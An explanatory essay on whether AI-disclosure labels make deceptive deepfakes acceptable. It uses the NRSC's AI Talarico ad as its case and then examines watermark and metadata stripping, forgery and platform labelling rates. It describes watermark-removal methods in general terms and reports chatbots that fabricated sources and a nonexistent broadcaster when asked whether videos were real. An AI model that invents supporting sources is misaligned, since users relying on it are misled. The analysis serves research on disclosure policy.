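# Whether disclosure makes deceptive AI content acceptable when labels are missed or removed

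## What disclosure is, and the rule it is meant to justify

Disclosure of AI-generated content means telling people, or the software that handles a file, that AI made or altered it. Lawmakers, social media platforms and AI companies often allow realistic fabrications on the condition that they are disclosed. For example, a made-up video of a real politician may be published as long as the people who see it can learn that it is made up. This rule may be a fair compromise between banning such content and allowing it without restriction, but that depends on whether viewers actually receive the disclosure and whether it tells them what they need to know.

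### A "dramatic reading"

On 11 March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of the Republicans in the US Senate, released an 85-second online advertisement against James Talarico, a Texas state representative who had won the Democratic nomination for the Senate the week before. The ad shows a lifelike, AI-generated Talarico smiling in front of a Texas flag and reading out old social media posts. The real Talarico won the seat in November, as Cobler reported in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (2026), but an election result is poor evidence of whether viewers thought the footage was real.

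The posts were genuine. Most dated from 2021, including one that said, "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country." The NRSC left out the context. Talarico wrote that post after a gunman killed eight people at spas in Atlanta. Fox News, which had found the post months earlier, quoted its opening words, which name Black Americans in a church, Mexican Americans in a store and Asian Americans in a spa. The Texas Tribune reported that his next post linked to news of a Department of Homeland Security report from Donald Trump's first term, which found that white supremacist extremists were the country's deadliest domestic terror threat. Later in the thread, Talarico wrote that he, as a white man, was susceptible to "the same radicalization". The ad includes that sentence but places two unrelated posts between it and the line about radicalized white men, so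 nothing nearby shows what "the same" refers to.

Campaigns have always quoted opponents carelessly or with hostility, but it is newer for a fake Talarico to comment on the posts between readings. According to the transcript that the NRSC published with the ad, he follows the line about white men with "So true, so true." He introduces other posts with "Oh I love this one too!" and "Oh this one is touching," and follows one with "Should have been a preacher." Dale noted for CNN in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that there is no evidence Talarico ever made these comments. They also don't fit well with what he was saying at the time. In an interview after the primary, Talarico stood by the principles in the posts but said he would probably have put them differently.

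The ad did carry a disclosure. The words "AI GENERATED" appear in small type in the bottom right corner, above the NRSC logo, for about three seconds near the start. They shrink and fade while the fake Talarico speaks, and stay that way for more than a minute. A slightly larger and darker version returns for the last five seconds. A narrator also calls the performance a "dramatic reading" at the beginning and the end, which tells listeners that it is a performance but not who or what is performing.

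An unnamed source familiar with the NRSC's thinking told Dale that the words were Talarico's own, and that the committee had only visualized them "within all legal and ethical parameters". The source had no comment on the added remarks. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, called the face and voice very good and admitted missing the disclosure on first viewing. Farid also objected that watching a candidate speak the words "lands differently" from reading them, and might reasonably count as deceptive even where the posts are real. Better lettering would not resolve that objection. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, in the group's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, called the mark "all but invisible" and closer to an admission of wrongdoing than an attempt at transparency.

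The NRSC had used the method in October 2025 against Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) describes the ad, in which an AI-generated Schumer grins and repeats his real remark about a government shutdown, "Every day gets better for us." A similar small mark appears below him. Schumer had made the remark to a news site that published only text, so the committee invented the voice, the face and the grin but kept his words, whereas it wrote new lines for Talarico.

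### Two things a viewer can get wrong

Whether either ad deceived anyone depends on what counts as deceiving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* starts from the dictionary definition, which is to cause someone to believe what is false. Many philosophers find this too broad, because it would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as a deceiver, along with a person who passes on an honest mistake. The traditional definition therefore requires the deceiver to intentionally cause a false belief that he or she knows or believes to be false. Under this definition, an attempt that fools nobody does not count as deception.

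Those refinements make more sense for judging a person's character than for judging a rule about published content. An election board or a platform has to decide about a video before anyone knows how many people it fooled, and can rarely prove what its maker intended. For judging such a rule, it is more useful to define deception broadly, as causing a false belief or trying to cause one.

The philosophical literature describes two ways to deceive people while telling the truth. A person can choose a true statement that implies something false. A person can also deceive an audience about something other than the statement's content, as in the encyclopedia's example of someone who tells the truth in a fake accent. "These are his real words" is therefore not a complete defence against a charge of deception, because the ad could still have misled people even if the NRSC didn't make up the posts.

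A viewer of the Talarico ad could wrongly believe that a camera recorded Talarico speaking, which is a mistake about who or what made the content. The viewer could also wrongly believe that Talarico at some point read his old posts aloud and enjoyed every line, which is a mistake about the event shown. In *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (2026), a fact-check for PolitiFact, Tuquero distinguishes the posts, which are real, from the clips of Talarico reading them, which are not.

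Viewers can be wrong about how content was made without being wrong about what happened, and the reverse is also possible. If AI renders a speech that somebody did deliver, word for word, viewers may wrongly believe that a camera recorded it but still know what was said. Genuine footage spliced to change its meaning may mislead them about what happened, even though they are right that a camera recorded it. *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, builds its framework on this independence. It sorts content by whether AI made it and whether it is likely to mislead, and gives examples of all four combinations. Using AI to remove strangers from the background of a photo is harmless enough, but an untouched photo with a false caption may do harm.

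A viewer of the Talarico ad who read and believed the words "AI GENERATED" would know that no camera had filmed the scene, but could not tell from them which sentences came from Talarico and which from the NRSC, because AI generated the sound of both. If anything, the phrase "dramatic reading" would suggest that all the sentences were Talarico's, since people who read aloud usually read what is on the page.

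Content of this sort is usually called a deepfake, meaning a realistic AI-generated or altered image, recording or video that falsely appears to be a genuine record of people, places or events. The European Union's AI Act defines the term similarly, as content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear "authentic or truthful", a phrase that covers both mistakes. But the European Commission's text of *Article 50* requires people to disclose only that AI generated or manipulated the content. A disclosure can fully meet that requirement without correcting a false belief about the event.

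### The kinds of disclosure

A disclosure is any signal that AI generated or altered a piece of content, whether the signal is meant for people or for machines. The main kinds are these:

- A visible watermark is a logo or text drawn into the image or video itself, such as the NRSC's corner lettering.
- An invisible watermark is a pattern hidden in the pixels or the sound that software can detect, such as Google's SynthID.
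- Provenance metadata is information about a file's origin, stored in the file but outside the picture or sound; Content Credentials, an industry standard also known as C2PA, adds a cryptographic signature.
- A creator-applied label is a notice that the person who posts the content adds to it.
- A platform-applied label is a notice that the platform adds automatically.

The word "label" is best kept for disclosures that viewers can see or hear, in the content or next to it. One example is the line "Altered or synthetic content" that accompanied the Schumer ad on YouTube. Metadata and invisible watermarks are not labels in this sense, since they tell viewers nothing until software reads them and displays a notice. European regulators make the same distinction. Under the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional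 capacity must tell people in a form they can perceive without special tools, and may not rely only on the machine-readable mark that the AI company embedded.

Labels also differ in what they tell the audience. A process label states how someone made the content ("AI-generated"), while a harm label warns that it may mislead. Wittenberg and colleagues introduced the distinction in their 2023 brief, where they called the aim of harm labels "impact-based", and used it again in a later research article, *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025). A process label directly concerns the belief about who or what made the content, but only a harm label addresses the belief about the event. Applying a harm label requires someone to judge what is misleading, which many platforms and legislators would rather avoid.

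### The disclosure condition

Under the rule at issue, called a disclosure condition, a law or policy permits content that it would otherwise bar as deceptive, as long as someone discloses the use of AI.

American election law contains many versions of this rule. By March 2026, twenty-eight states had passed laws on AI in political advertising, most of them focused on disclosure rather than an outright ban, according to a Public Citizen campaigner quoted in Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Texas is an exception, making it a crime to create and distribute a deepfake video with intent to deceive and to hurt a candidate or sway the result, but only within 30 days of an election. The Talarico ad came out nearly eight months before the general election and well before the May runoff in the Republican primary.

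Where no law requires disclosure, it survives as a professional norm. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Dale that campaigns were coming to treat synthetic media as something they can use openly as long as viewers know what they are seeing. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that 20 percent of Republican political consultants thought it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI without telling the public, while 68 percent thought it ethical with disclosure. Disclosure raised the share from 11 to 56 percent among Democratic consultants and from 6 to 41 percent among nonpartisan ones.

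Voters seem much less willing to make the trade. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) cites a poll of 1,568 likely voters in which around nine in ten called it "completely unacceptable" to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, with or without a disclosure. The survey questions differed, though, since an ad made wholly with AI need not impersonate anyone. The NRSC would also reply that Talarico did say what the posts contain, but that doesn't cover the line "So true, so true," which is not from the posts.

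A disclosure condition allows something otherwise forbidden as long as it is labelled, which a plain duty to disclose does not do. The EU has the duty. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make deepfakes has had to disclose them clearly, at the latest when a person first encounters the content, with a lighter version of the duty for evident satire, fiction and art. But under *Recital 137* in the preamble to the Act, as published by the European Commission, compliance should not be read as a sign that the content is lawful. A labelled deepfake may still break another law.

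The argument for disclosure is roughly that a deepfake is objectionable because it deceives, and deception requires a false belief. If viewers learn in time that AI made the footage, they never form that belief, and there is no deception left to forbid. Satirists, film-makers and campaigns can then keep using a tool that has many honest uses. This is a serious answer to deception, but its starting point is disputable, since people may object to impersonation even when the audience knows about it.

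Disclosure also has practical advantages. Wittenberg and colleagues wrote in the 2023 brief that platforms may find it easier and less contentious to establish how someone made a file than whether it is true. They added that a public divided over fact-checkers may accept a neutral label about how content was made more readily than a verdict on its truth. In the United States, proposals to regulate campaign deepfakes face free-speech objections under the First Amendment, and a labelling requirement restricts speakers less than a ban does.

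### From the mark to the viewer's judgement

All of this assumes that the disclosure gets through to the viewer, which takes six steps. First, a person or a piece of software marks the content. Second, the mark survives what happens to the file afterwards, such as compression, cropping, screen recording or deliberate removal. Losing the disclosure at this step, whether on purpose or by accident, is called stripping. Third, the mark is shown, which for metadata and invisible watermarks means that a platform detects it and displays a label. Fourth, the viewer notices the label. Fifth, the viewer understands it, and does not take "AI-generated" to mean, for example, that an editor touched up the colours. Sixth, that understanding changes how the viewer judges the content.

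Every step has to succeed, because each one can help only the viewers for whom the earlier steps worked. A perfectly worded label does nothing for a person who watches a cropped copy. The steps also vary with the kind of disclosure. The NRSC's lettering was part of the picture, so viewers could see it without a platform detecting it first, but cropping the bottom of the frame would have removed it. For Farid, the disclosure at first failed at the fourth step, because the lettering was on the screen and he did not notice it, even though he is a specialist in fake video.

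Lawmakers have most control over the early steps, since they can order a campaign to attach a label and can prescribe its size and wording. Ensuring that the label survives is harder because many parties handle the file. Garina, in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026), noted that the EU's voluntary code calls for AI companies to combine metadata, watermarks and other tools because no single technique meets the law's requirements, but only encourages platforms to preserve the labels publishers add. Draft EU guidelines generally did not treat a platform that only hosts such content as its deployer. Lawmakers cannot order viewers to complete the last three steps: noticing the label, understanding it and thinking again.

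The final step can also succeed for one belief but not the other. A viewer may fully accept that AI produced the Talarico footage and still think that he looks back on those posts with delight.

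## How AI marks work and how they are removed

AI companies label their output with visible watermarks, signed metadata and invisible watermarks. These marks are in different places, so different changes remove them.

### Visible watermarks

Software draws a visible watermark over the picture before the user downloads the file, and anyone who knows what the mark means can read it. The mark survives most everyday handling because it consists of ordinary pixels. Recompression blurs it slightly, and a screen recording copies it. Cropping removes a mark that stays in a corner, like the NRSC's lettering. OpenAI's video generator Sora adds a small logo beside the word "Sora" that moves around the frame throughout the clip, which makes it harder to crop out.

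Painting over such a logo is easier, because software that can generate a plausible picture can also generate a plausible background to replace the logo. OpenAI released the Sora 2 model on 30 September 2025, and within a week removal tutorials had reached YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can*. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* describes half a dozen websites that offered to remove the logo. The outlet tried three, and each removed it in seconds. Farid, the Berkeley forensics specialist, told 404 Media that the removers were predictable, since people had released similar code or services within hours of earlier launches.

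NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested how useful Sora would be to someone who wanted to deceive people (Rubinson and Chomnalez, *OpenAI's Sora*, 2025). Its analysts asked Sora for videos of 20 false claims that had recently spread online. They left out claims about named officials because Sora's rules barred public figures. Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 at the first attempt. A free online tool then removed the watermark from a video in about four minutes, leaving a slight blur where the logo had been.

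A careful viewer might spot that blur. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos on YouTube and TikTok, told Axios that viewers should look for a "spongy block", but said that some removals are nearly imperceptible, especially in simple scenes. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready*, a republished New York Times report, mentions a video from a Russian campaign about corruption in Ukraine whose makers had crudely obscured the watermarks. Sora 2 Pro videos came without a logo, so there was none to remove. Rubinson and Chomnalez found that three Sora clips of police supposedly pepper-spraying protesters drew millions of views with the logo still on them.

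People who doubt a video may ask a chatbot about it, but chatbots also depend on the visible watermark. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports a second NewsGuard test, which used 20 Sora videos that promoted false claims. Analysts uploaded each video to three chatbots, with and without the watermark, and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which produced 40 answers per chatbot for each version. Without the watermark, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95 percent of the time, ChatGPT 92.5 percent and Gemini 78 percent. With the watermark, the failure rates fell to 30 percent, 7.5 percent and zero, respectively.

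These rates count refusals as failures, which seems fair because a refusal doesn't tell the user whether the content is AI-generated. But many of the failures were worse than refusals. ChatGPT and Gemini both told the analysts that news sources supported a story about the arrest of a six-year-old immigrant, which was fabricated. The logo itself misled Grok, which attributed a watermarked clip to "Sora News", a broadcaster that does not exist. The chatbots rarely warned users that they could not detect AI content (2.5 to 13 percent of tests).

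OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT could not determine whether content is AI-generated, even though OpenAI had made the videos. By contrast, Gemini recognized all five Google images that the analysts tried after removing the visible mark, though five images is a very small test. Google said that its app could check for the company's invisible watermark. A hidden mark can remain after the visible one is removed, but it helps only people whose software checks for it.

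### Signed metadata

Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes how software creates these records. When a generator or camera makes a file, software writes statements, called assertions, about which tool made it and what edits followed. It also computes a hash, a short string derived from the file's contents that changes if they change at all. The software combines the assertions and the hash into a claim and signs it with a private key. The result is a manifest, which is usually stored in the file with the picture or sound.

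To read a manifest, viewers need software called a validator, which anyone may build because the standard is open. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes its three checks. The validator looks for a signed manifest, confirms that the signer holds a valid certificate from a list of trusted parties, and recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If all three succeed, the file has not changed since the signer signed it. A company could still sign a false statement, so the record deserves only as much trust as the signer.

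The signature makes tampering with the record detectable, but it does not keep the record attached to the file. Changing "made with AI" to "taken with a camera" breaks the signature, which a validator will detect. But someone can instead delete the whole manifest, leaving an ordinary file that looks no more suspicious than the great majority of files, which never had one.

Metadata is therefore the most fragile of the three marks. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can strip or break it. A screen recording or an image regenerated by another model is a new file, so it lacks the old manifest. Cropping and recompression alter the contents, so the hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard can avoid this by adding a new signed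 record that refers to the old one, but every program in the chain has to do the same. Much of the loss is accidental, since platforms often discard metadata when they process an upload.

C2PA's specification provides a way to recover a lost manifest. The company that made the file stores a copy of the manifest in a searchable repository and links it to the content with a second identifier, either an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a compact description of how the content looks or sounds, which software can compute again from a copy of the content. Software that finds a file without a manifest can use either identifier to look up the stored one.

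### Invisible watermarks

Google's SynthID is the most widely documented invisible watermark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. By October 2025, Google had put it on more than ten billion images and video frames.

SynthID uses two neural networks. An encoder, *f*, takes a finished image *x* and returns an almost identical one that contains the hidden pattern. A decoder, *g*, examines any image and judges whether the pattern is there. The developers train the two networks together on this problem:

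$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\varepsilon$$

Here *τ* is a random everyday change, such as compression or rotation, and *ℓ* is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalizes the networks when the decoder misses a marked image, and the second when it flags an unmarked one. Training minimizes the average penalty over many images and changes, so the networks learn a pattern that survives such changes. The condition on the right keeps the mark invisible. In it, *d* measures how different the two images look, and *ε* is the largest difference the developers will accept. Raising *ε* makes the watermark sturdier but easier to see. The mark can also carry a short message, such as a code for the model that made the image.

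Unlike a hash check, a watermark decoder produces a score, and the image counts as marked if the score exceeds a threshold. A low threshold catches more damaged watermarks but also flags more genuine photographs. Researchers therefore fix a false-alarm rate and report how many marked images the decoder finds at that rate. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a platform that checked a million unmarked photographs would wrongly flag about a thousand.

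Stricter detection thresholds reduce false alarms but can cause a decoder to miss most watermarks. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) measured how well HiDDeN, a 2018 watermark, withstood a set of attacks. The decoder found the watermark in 82 percent of cases when the threshold allowed one false alarm in ten, and in 1 percent when it allowed one in a hundred million.

Only someone with access to the decoder can read the mark. Companies have reason to limit access because an attacker who can query a decoder freely can keep altering an image until the decoder no longer detects the watermark. Access has still widened. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and it offers a public tool that checks files for both SynthID and Content Credentials. According to OpenAI, the tool supports images, audio files and PDFs, but not video, and detects marks only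 on material from OpenAI's own products. When it finds no marks, it does not report whether OpenAI's tools made the file.

### What invisible watermarks withstand

Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, with seven watermarks whose code is public. They marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 everyday changes, including rotations, filters, added text and compression. The table gives the rounded percentage of marked images that each decoder found, with thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

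| Watermark | All 30 changes, random strength | Spatial changes, random strength | Several changes combined, harshest settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | over 99 | over 99 | 98 |
| WAM | 91 | 84 | 56 |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 89 | 68 | 31 |
| TrustMark-Q | 79 | 41 | 21 |
| VideoSeal 0.0 | 79 | 56 | 28 |
| StegaStamp | 72 | 25 | 27 |
| InvisMark | 70 | 61 | 7 |
| TrustMark-P | 66 | 38 | 4 |

The exact figure for SynthID-O in the first column is 99.98 percent. In a separate study with 10,000 human ratings for each watermark, people reported the fewest added flaws with SynthID-O and the most with StegaStamp, so SynthID-O did not reach this figure by being more visible. Google chose which changes to test and trains SynthID to withstand that kind, so the comparison probably favors its product. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a good invisible watermark can survive the changes images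 ordinarily go through.

Watermarks are harder to preserve when someone is trying to remove them. Abud and colleagues ran a tougher test on 32 invisible watermarks, not including SynthID. They applied 34 kinds of change, from compression to methods designed for removal, to 1,000 images from each of two collections. Many recent watermarks survived moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops. Many that survived all of these still failed when the researchers rotated the image by 30 degrees, because their decoders could no longer line up the pattern. StegaStamp ranked near the bottom of Google's table but was among the most robust in this test, so a watermark's ranking depends heavily on which changes the testers include.

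Regeneration, in which another AI model redraws the image, did the most damage. It keeps roughly what the image depicts but replaces the fine detail that holds the watermark. For most watermarks that software adds to a finished image, the decoder recovered the hidden message little better than by guessing. Watermarks built into the generation process were much more resistant, especially two that alter the random noise from which the image starts. SynthID is in the more vulnerable group because Google chose to mark finished images so that one watermark would work for all its models. In a test on only 20 images, *MarkNull* (2026) found that SynthID withstood a weaker attack but not stronger ones.

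Removal usually lowers picture quality somewhat. Regeneration often changes an image noticeably, while methods designed to erase watermarks damaged the mark about as much but the picture less. An attacker may not mind the lost quality, because viewers of a fabricated scene have no original to compare it with. Attacks were less effective on larger images, with average detection across 24 watermarks and 39 versions of the attacks rising from 59 percent on the smallest to 72.5 percent on the largest. Decoders shrink a large image before reading it, which smooths out some of the attacker's changes.

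These figures are all for still images, so they are only a rough guide to video, but they suggest that lawmakers should not expect marks to be permanent. California's AI Transparency Act calls for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. Young and colleagues replied that novices can remove visible marks and skilled attackers can remove even the best invisible ones.

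### Forged marks

People can also add AI marks to genuine recordings. A politician filmed taking a bribe, for example, would benefit from an AI logo on the footage. Visible watermarks offer no protection against this, since anyone can draw a logo on a real video. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary of the company's report, warns that people who take such marks at face value may not consult better evidence.

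Signed records are harder to forge, but even an accurate record can mislead. Young and colleagues describe a person who takes a real photograph and uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit. The tool correctly records that AI modified the image, but if a platform displays only "AI-generated or modified", the photograph looks fake. The researchers propose showing a small copy of the original and highlighting the edited area, so people can judge whether the edit matters.

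Someone can also sign a fabricated image with a stolen certificate and a statement that a camera took it. A validator will reject the image only if someone has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date. Personal computers are a particular weakness because their owners control every program on them and can make signing software sign false statements.

Someone could copy the pattern of an invisible watermark from a marked image to a real one. Google tries to prevent this by making each pattern depend on the image that carries it, so that it will not work on another. As a further safeguard, Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting a watermark only if the image also matches a stored fingerprint of something the generator produced. Abud and colleagues found that, with most of the watermarks they tested, applying the same method a second time erased the first mark, so an outsider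 could replace one company's identifier with another.

Microsoft's cases are scenarios, so they do not show how often forgery happens. They still matter for a disclosure condition because, if genuine footage can carry an AI label, viewers have a reason to doubt labels in general, and people with something to hide can dismiss real footage as AI-generated.

### Models that need not mark anything

All three marks depend on a company that is willing to apply them. A hosted service can add them before the user receives the file. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and people who run one on their own computers also control the code around it, so they can skip a watermark that a separate program adds after generation. A watermark built into the model is harder to avoid, but anyone who has the parameters can alter them. Young and colleagues state that malicious content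 from open-source models will not carry these disclosures.

When the New York Times asked about deceptive Sora videos, OpenAI defended itself by saying that Sora was one of dozens of such tools and that many had no safeguards. Farid told 404 Media that someone would eventually release a comparable model without safeguards. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that a California law will forbid hosting platforms from knowingly offering generators that do not embed durable disclosures, starting in January 2027. The law may keep such generators off large, well-known sites, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

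When content has no mark, the fallback is software that looks for other signs of AI generation. Young and colleagues guess that Microsoft's own detectors might be right about 95 percent of the time on content from familiar generators when nobody is trying to evade detection. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors scored below 70 percent. They add that people will trust a better detector more, so its remaining mistakes will do more harm.

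### Why use marks at all?

Farid and Rachel Tobac, head of the security company SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that easy removal was no reason to give up watermarks. Tobac called them "the bare minimum". Many people who post AI images are not trying to hide how they made them, and an automatic mark discloses it without any effort from them. Marks also expose careless or hurried deceivers, though not determined ones, so the use of marks does not guarantee that every AI image carries one.

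There is a stronger case for using several marks together. OpenAI combines Content Credentials with SynthID because they fail in different circumstances. Metadata can record in detail how someone made and edited a file, but a screenshot removes it. A watermark holds much less information but will often survive the screenshot. A second mark therefore helps a great deal when the first is lost by accident, but it helps less against deliberate removal, since a person who has defeated one mark can go on to the next. Even so, each additional mark takes more time and skill to remove, and removing it may reduce picture quality. Gowal and colleagues, who regard perfect security as impossible, aim to make attacks require substantial resources. Young and colleagues still expect governments and organized criminals to be able to defeat every available method.

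Young and colleagues also examined what a validator could conclude about files that carry a manifest and an invisible watermark and have a stored fingerprint. They listed 60 possible combinations of results after various attacks and errors. Twenty of these combinations justify high confidence in the file's recorded origin, though this does not mean that a third of files would pass. In all twenty, either the manifest is present and passes its checks, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. A fingerprint match is never enough, because fingerprints are meant to match files that are merely similar.

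The watermark can recover a manifest that someone deleted, but the hash will match only if the content is unchanged. If a platform has recompressed the image, the watermark may still be readable while the hash no longer matches, and the result falls into the low-confidence group. Young and colleagues advise against showing such results to the public, or at least want platforms to distinguish them clearly. This advice suits someone who wants to prove exactly where a file came from. But the watermark alone would be enough for a viewer who only needs to know that AI made an image, and a platform that followed the stricter advice would leave that image unlabeled.

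## What platforms keep, strip and show

Platforms re-encode most uploads to make copies for different screens and connection speeds, and these copies keep only the metadata that the platform chooses to carry over. A platform can therefore read a mark in an upload's metadata and show a label but still pass on an unmarked file, or it can discard the mark without reading it.

Companies publish little about how they handle marks, so most of the evidence comes from outsiders who upload files and check what happens to them. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran the most detailed test so far, on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. They uploaded their own AI files to see what platforms do with intact marks, and collected 10,722 public posts to see how much of the content in circulation is labeled.

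### Seventeen files on four platforms

For the upload test, the researchers asked ten popular AI tools for a photorealistic image and a video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one of the two, which left 17 files. Fifteen contained a machine-readable mark, and the other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark. On 21 September the researchers posted the files from empty accounts with standard settings, and checked for labels 24 hours later. YouTube accepted only the eight videos, so there were 59 uploads. The platforms labelled 36 of them, or 61 percent.

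| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Labels visible without a click | Labelled share of posts on risky topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 60% | 19% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 100% | 11% |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 100% | 1% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 82% | 5% |

The upload figures come from this test, and the other figures describe the 10,722 collected posts. The ranking is rough because, with 17 files, one file changes a platform's rate by about six percentage points.

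Eleven files had Content Credentials that a public checker could verify. Platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads of those files, compared with 8 of the 21 uploads of the others. Instagram labelled all eleven. TikTok, which lists Content Credentials among the signals it uses, labelled seven and missed both of OpenAI's files. X labelled no files without verifiable credentials, but YouTube labelled a Luma clip that had no machine-readable mark, perhaps because of a detection system it introduced in May 2026.

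All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini, but they labelled only one of seven uploads from the Chinese generator Kling. Kling's files had metadata in a field called "AIGC", which China's labelling standard prescribes. Three of the four platforms labelled a clip with the same field from another generator, HappyHorse, so an unfamiliar format can't fully explain the missing labels.

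Mismatched formats had caused trouble earlier in the year. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), an industry standards body, works out which metadata each platform seemed to be reading in March 2026. Meta's image generator wrote its disclosure in an ordinary metadata field. Google and OpenAI put the same information inside Content Credentials, but used different versions of the specification. Instagram apparently read the ordinary field and ignored Content Credentials, while LinkedIn did the opposite. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's version of Content Credentials. The marks arrived intact, and nobody in this chain was trying to deceive anyone. IPTC advised AI companies to write the disclosure in both places.

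### What remains in the file

Before deleting their posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded them where the platform allowed it and repeated their checks. Most of the original marks were gone. Those that remained were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can read, which suggests that the invisible watermark SynthID survived processing that removed the metadata. This fits Google's results on everyday changes to images, but only four of the 17 files originally had a SynthID mark.

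TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own label into the file, both as ordinary metadata and as Content Credentials. If someone saves a labelled TikTok video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform can read that label. Some YouTube downloads also contained Content Credentials. Instagram and X generally showed the label only on the page, so the downloaded file didn't contain it.

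In a case from 2025, a YouTube channel that specializes in AI-generated explosions posted a clip of what looked like a nuclear blast. The creator disclosed in the description and hashtags that it was synthetic, and YouTube showed a notice. The clip then appeared on TikTok without any disclosure, presented as real footage from Iran. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group AI Forensics, found it among the top 30 TikTok results for the hashtag "trump". The original creator had met any ordinary disclosure condition, but this did not help the people who saw the copy.

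### Labels behind a click

Platforms that detect AI content do not always tell viewers. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, that many platforms read Content Credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

Instagram and YouTube put some of their AI labels only in a post's description, where few viewers will look because it takes one or two clicks to open. In the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, 40 percent of Instagram's labels and 18 percent of YouTube's appeared only there, while TikTok and X showed all of theirs directly. Instagram's lead in the upload test is therefore smaller than it looks. If 60 percent of the labels on its test uploads were visible without a click, a viewer who did not click would have seen a label on about half of the files.

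Placement has improved somewhat. In June 2025 Stanusch and colleagues found that Instagram's web version showed no AI labels, but it was showing them by August 2026. But TikTok still lets creators disclose AI in a caption instead of using its official label, and a hashtag at the end of a long caption is hidden until the viewer expands the text.

The wording also varies. Instagram's label reads "AI info", TikTok's automatic label reads "Contains AI-generated media", and X's reads "Made with AI". Viewers may miss a label in plain view, and they are very unlikely to notice one in a collapsed description.

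### Deepfakes already in circulation

Files that come straight from a generator are the easy case. To study other files, Rijsbosch and colleagues used new accounts to search each platform for 20 keywords. Fifteen, such as "war", "trump" and "migrants", concerned topics where false content could harm the public. The other five, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", concerned AI itself.

Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts. At least two of them coded each post independently, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They counted a post as a deepfake if it met the definition in the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission interprets it. They judged each post as a viewer with little digital experience would after watching it once at normal speed. They found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts on risky topics. Of those 43, 14 (33 percent) carried a label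 on the platform. Some of these labels were applied by creators, so the platforms' own detection accounts for less than 33 percent.

The 59 deepfakes with available view counts, including some found with the AI keywords, had a median of 160,000 views and a mean of 8 million. The researchers found fabricated war footage, many AI depictions of politicians, and deepfake segments within longer compilations.

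Because the sample is only 43, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true labelling rate is wide, from about 20 to 47 percent. Even at 47 percent, more than half of the deepfakes on risky topics would have no label. The coders also missed some AI content, since five posts they had not identified as AI-made carried AI labels. The data therefore don't show whether platforms label the most convincing fakes more or less often than those a trained viewer can spot.

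Visible watermarks added few disclosures beyond those in platform labels and captions. Of 141 posts that the researchers judged to be AI-generated or 3D-rendered, 31 had a notice in the picture itself, and 25 of those also had a platform label or a mention of AI in the caption. In 14 cases the notice was only Gemini's small symbol in the corner, which viewers can't recognize as a sign of AI unless they know the logo.

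The fall from 61 percent in the upload test to 33 percent in circulation has several likely causes. Posts in circulation may be copies of copies, screen recordings or the output of tools that don't add marks, and some people remove marks on purpose. Labelling rates were much higher for content that the researchers found through the AI keywords. Someone who writes "madewithai" under a video is presumably more willing to label it and less likely to have stripped its metadata. If so, platforms label content most reliably when the poster isn't trying to hide that it was made with AI.

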